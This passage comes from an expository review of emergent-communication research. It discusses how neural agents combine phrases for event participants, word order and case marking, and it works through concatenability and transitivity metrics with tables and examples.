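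| Test events | Hidden participants | Flat | Object-centred | Marked as significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ordinary** | 1 | 6.5 | 6.2 | no |
| **Ordinary** | 2 | 16 | 14 | yes |
| **Ordinary** | 3 | 28 | 25 | yes |
| **Unusual** | 1 | 8.9 | 8.3 | no |
| **Unusual** | 2 | 24 | 21 | yes |
| **Unusual** | 3 | 41 | 39 | no |

The object-centred agents did better in every row, but only modestly. With one hidden participant, where the message is only a phrase, the differences are not significant.

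### Can two phrases replace a sentence?

A low loss doesn't show how agents combine information about two participants, so Bosc and Vincent measure concatenability. Let m₁ be the message when only the first participant is hidden, m₂ the message when only the second is, and m* the message when both are. Joining m₁ and m₂ gives either m₁₂ or m₂₁, depending on which comes first.

Let l(m) be the receiver's loss when both participants are hidden and it gets message m. The receiver's concatenability is

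C_R = E[l(m*) − min(l(m₁₂), l(m₂₁))],

where E is the average over events with two hidden participants. It is 0 if the better of the two joined messages is as informative as the real one on average, and negative if it is less informative.

The sender's concatenability is based on u(m), the logarithm of the probability that the sender would produce m:

C_S = E[max(u(m₁₂), u(m₂₁)) − u(m*)].

Both scores use the better order, so they don't show whether order matters. Bosc and Vincent measure this with transitivity, which here has nothing to do with transitive verbs:

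T_R = E|l(m₁₂) − l(m₂₁)|,
T_S = E|u(m₁₂) − u(m₂₁)|.

In a hypothetical example, a rat is eating a cat. The sender describes the rat alone as *k a*, the cat alone as *n o*, and both together as *k n o*.

| Message | Probability of a correct reconstruction | Loss l | Probability that the sender produces it | Logarithm u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ***k n o* (real message)** | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
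| ***k a n o*** | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| ***n o k a*** | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

For this event, the receiver's concatenability is 0.51 − 1.20 = −0.69, and its transitivity is 3.91 − 1.20 = 2.71. The sender's concatenability is −2.30 + 0.69 = −1.61, and its transitivity is 6.91 − 2.30 = 4.61. The receiver can interpret two phrases placed side by side, but only if the phrase for the eater comes first.

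Bosc and Vincent found these averages and standard deviations:

| | Flat | Object-centred | Marked as significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Receiver's concatenability** | −6.1 ± 3.8 | −3.2 ± 2.4 | yes |
| **Sender's concatenability** | −29 ± 13 | −26 ± 15 | no |
| **Receiver's transitivity** | 3.4 ± 3.2 | 11 ± 10 | yes |
| **Sender's transitivity** | 10 ± 9 | 15 ± 12 | no |

With object-centred networks, a joined message typically makes the correct reconstruction about 25 times less likely than the real message (e^3.2 ≈ 25). With flat networks the factor is about 450. Both factors are large partly because they cover 36 features at once. The drop of 3.2 adds roughly a quarter to the object-centred networks' usual loss for two hidden participants, and the drop of 6.1 adds over a third to the flat networks' loss. So the object-centred receivers got much of the information from phrases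 they had learned in other rounds, although joined messages were still worse than real ones on average.

The sender's scores are much weaker evidence for phrases. Bosc and Vincent describe the object-centred networks as better on both the sender's and the receiver's scores, but the difference in the sender's scores isn't significant, and both values are very low. A score of −26 means the sender is about 200 billion times less likely to produce the joined message than its own message.

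The length penalty probably explains part of this. Two average phrases would take about 8.4 symbols, while the average message about two hidden participants has only 5.24. A sender that saves symbols will shorten its phrases when it combines them, as people do when they say "the lady" the first time and "she" later. A low score for the sender therefore doesn't rule out reusable phrases, but it shows that the senders rarely join them unchanged.

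### Word order in the invented codes

In one trained code, the sender described a certain PATIENT as *24 79 25* and a certain MISC participant as *105 16 105*. When both were hidden, it shortened and combined these phrases into *105 79 24*, with one symbol from the MISC phrase followed by two from the PATIENT phrase in reverse order. This code almost always put MISC before PATIENT. In a second code, the order varied. Its phrase for the same PATIENT was *105 47*. The message for one event, *34 47*, ended with the 47 from this phrase, while the message for another, *105 16*, began with the 105.

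Bosc and Vincent calculated transitivity only for runs with above-median concatenability, because the order of two phrases means little if the agents can't use them together. In these runs, object-centred networks were about 60,000 times more likely to produce a correct reconstruction with the better order than with the worse one. For flat networks, the better order made a correct reconstruction about 30 times more likely. The effect of order varied widely across object-centred runs, as the large standard deviation shows.

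The sender and receiver also tended to agree on the order. In 29 runs, both had above-median concatenability, and in 23 of these they preferred the same order for every pair of roles. The preferences in these 23 runs were never circular, as they would be with AGENT before PATIENT, PATIENT before MISC and MISC before AGENT. With three roles, two of the eight possible sets of preferences are circular, so random preferences would avoid them in all 23 runs only about once in 750 tries. This is good evidence that agents settled on a consistent order of roles, though not necessarily a strict one, because Bosc and Vincent counted an order as preferred even if it won only 51 per cent of the time.

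A phrase can also show a participant's role by itself, as a Russian noun does with its case ending. To check for this, Bosc and Vincent trained a simple classifier to guess a participant's role from the phrase about it. The classifier was wrong about half the time for both kinds of networks, so many phrases seem to have left the role unclear.

In their examples, an entity's name also changed with its role. In the first code, one entity was *24 79 25* as a PATIENT, *79 24 24 79 24* as an AGENT and *79 24 72* as MISC. The symbols 24 and 79 appear in all three, perhaps as a shared root. In the second code, the same entity was *105 47* as a PATIENT and *18 1 18* as an AGENT, with no symbols in common. Such a code would have one name for a rat that eats and an unrelated name for a rat that is eaten. Concatenability doesn't detect this problem, because it compares phrases and sentences only within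 the same event, where each participant keeps its role.

### A sentence without a verb

The main limitation of the experiment is that the sender never has to convey the relation, since the receiver already sees it, and the length penalty discourages mentioning it. If both agents can see that something is eating something else, the message is comparable to "rat, cat", perhaps with an indication of who is eating. The study shows how agents combine arguments but not how they express a predicate, and Baroni's "rat eating, cat eaten" requires both.

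Bosc and Vincent let both agents see the relation to keep the messages easy to analyse. A natural extension would be to hide it too. An event with two participants would then give seven rounds instead of three. In one of them, only the relation would be hidden, so the message might be a verb. We could check whether this message stayed the same when a dog ate the cat instead, and whether joining it with the phrases for the two animals, in the best of the six possible orders, could replace the full message.

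The agents didn't have to discover the roles either. Each participant came with one of three role labels, and the networks represented these labels much more prominently than any of the 18 features. Bosc and Vincent acknowledge that this made it easy to organise messages by role. An agent that learned from video would first have to notice what eaters and builders have in common. The features also give clues to the roles, since a participant that scores high on causing the event is probably the AGENT.

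### Two shapes in one picture

Games about spatial relations don't have this limit, because the agents also have to communicate the relation. Feng, An and Lu (2023), in *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*, used pictures of two objects. Five kinds of object and four relations, such as "above" and "to the right of", made 100 combinations. The agents trained on 80 of these and sent messages of six symbols, each chosen from the same set of five.

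When the sender and receiver saw the same picture of the target, they learned codes that failed once the pictures differed. When they trained on different pictures of the same combination, with new sizes, angles and positions each time, they reached almost 80 per cent accuracy on the 20 held-out combinations, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

This accuracy is weaker evidence of words for relations than it seems. A sender could name only the two objects, starting with the higher one, or with the one on the right if they were level. If the 20 held-out combinations were chosen at random and all appeared as candidates, the receiver could still succeed about 75 per cent of the time.

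In a more convincing test, Feng and colleagues trained a new network to identify the held-out combinations from the sender's messages, and it was right in 90.8 per cent of cases. Knowing only the two objects and their order would not be enough for this, so the messages must have contained more information about the relation. But the new network could learn from messages about these same combinations, so the result doesn't show that the sender had one reusable word for "above".

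In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages in Multi-entity Referential Games*, Akkerman, Le and Alhama (2024) placed two of 50 black shapes, such as an eagle and a rabbit, in a grid with four positions. The agents saw either a picture of the grid or one of four kinds of graph whose nodes and links represented the shapes and their positions. With 19 distractors, the agents often picked the right grid more than 70 per cent of the time.

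Akkerman and colleagues calculated topographic similarity separately for shapes and positions. Agents whose graphs put the position on the link between the two shapes had codes that were regular mainly for shapes. The other codes were regular mainly for positions. The score for positions was higher when the researchers treated both positions as a single unit, which suggests that some agents used one symbol for a pair of positions, such as "top left and bottom right", without indicating which shape was where.

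A complete description has to link each shape to its own position. This is the problem of the two rats again, and Akkerman and colleagues note that human languages can solve it with word order or case marking. Their game gives agents very little reason to solve it. There are 14,700 possible grids, and only one is the target with its two shapes swapped. If the 19 distractors are random, they include the swapped grid in about one round in 770. Agents could describe the target as "eagle, rabbit, top left, bottom right", in any order, and hardly ever lose because of it.

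However, describing only the two occupied positions would let the receiver succeed only about 29 per cent of the time, because a sixth of all grids have the same positions occupied. Codes that were regular mainly for positions must therefore have conveyed the shapes too, but less regularly. Including the swapped grid in every round would be a simple test of whether agents can learn to link shapes and positions.

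Few researchers seem to have moved on to events with several participants. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) notes that earlier work mostly concerns names for objects and has explored verbs much less. *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) observes that most existing models do not explicitly encode relations between objects. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (November 2026), Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues still used one-symbol messages that pick out one object, which is enough for studying how a large group comes to share its words. They also point to older simulations of word order and case marking, some of which predate the current wave of neural agents.

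### Agents that learn a grammar first

Another approach is to teach agents a small language with verbs and then observe how they change it. This can show when agents keep verbs and case markers, but not how they would invent them, because the experimenters supply both.

*Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2023) used 10 participants and 8 actions, which make 720 events. The verb always came last, so it showed where each event's description ended. In one language, the subject always came first, so "Tom Jerry chase" meant that Tom chases Jerry. In the other, the subject and object could come in either order. Both languages had a marker, *mk*, that followed the object two-thirds of the time, as in "Tom Jerry mk chase". The marker is redundant when the order is fixed, but when the order is free, it is the only way to tell who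 is chasing whom.

The agents first learned a language from examples and reproduced its proportions of orders and markers almost exactly. They then played a reconstruction game. During the game, agents with the fixed order used the marker less and less, although longer sentences were not penalised. Of the 20 pairs with the free order, 14 came to prefer putting the object first, two came to prefer putting the subject first, and four had no clear preference. These pairs used the marker in about 55 per cent of sentences on average. People in a similar experiment mostly kept both orders and relied more on the marker.

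Before the game, receivers understood only 38.7 per cent of new sentences in the free-order language. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the language's ambiguity, but that can't be the full explanation. A perfect receiver would understand every sentence with a marker and half of those without, or

2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 83 per cent.

Accuracy was about that high for events from training, but after the game it peaked at 61.5 per cent for new events, so the agents also had trouble with new combinations of participants and actions. *NeLLCom-X* (2024) found a similar trade-off between word order and marking in networks that act as both sender and receiver, although many settled on languages that were still redundant.

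Often, the participants show who did what. "Cake Alice eat" is clear in any order because cakes don't eat. In *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2025), half of the 20 participants could fill either role and the other half only one. The agents had no concept of living things, so they could learn which participants fit which roles only from how often each appeared in them. Learning the language had no effect on where they used the case marker. Once they began communicating, they dropped it in many sentences, but kept it more often when both participants could have been the subject. The effect was small in one of the three languages, and the agents relied more on word order than people do. Still, the result suggests that agents can learn to leave roles to context, as Baroni hopes, and mark them mainly where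 context isn't enough.

*Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents come to place related words close together, as human speakers tend to do. In most conditions, the agents either settled on one dominant order or put short phrases before long ones, which brings related words closer only if the verb comes first. They consistently preferred to keep related words close only when the receiver had to interpret the sentence word by word. Mordatch and Abbeel observed a related effect in their two-agent game, where the sender usually named the action first because the receiver could then start moving before it knew the destination.
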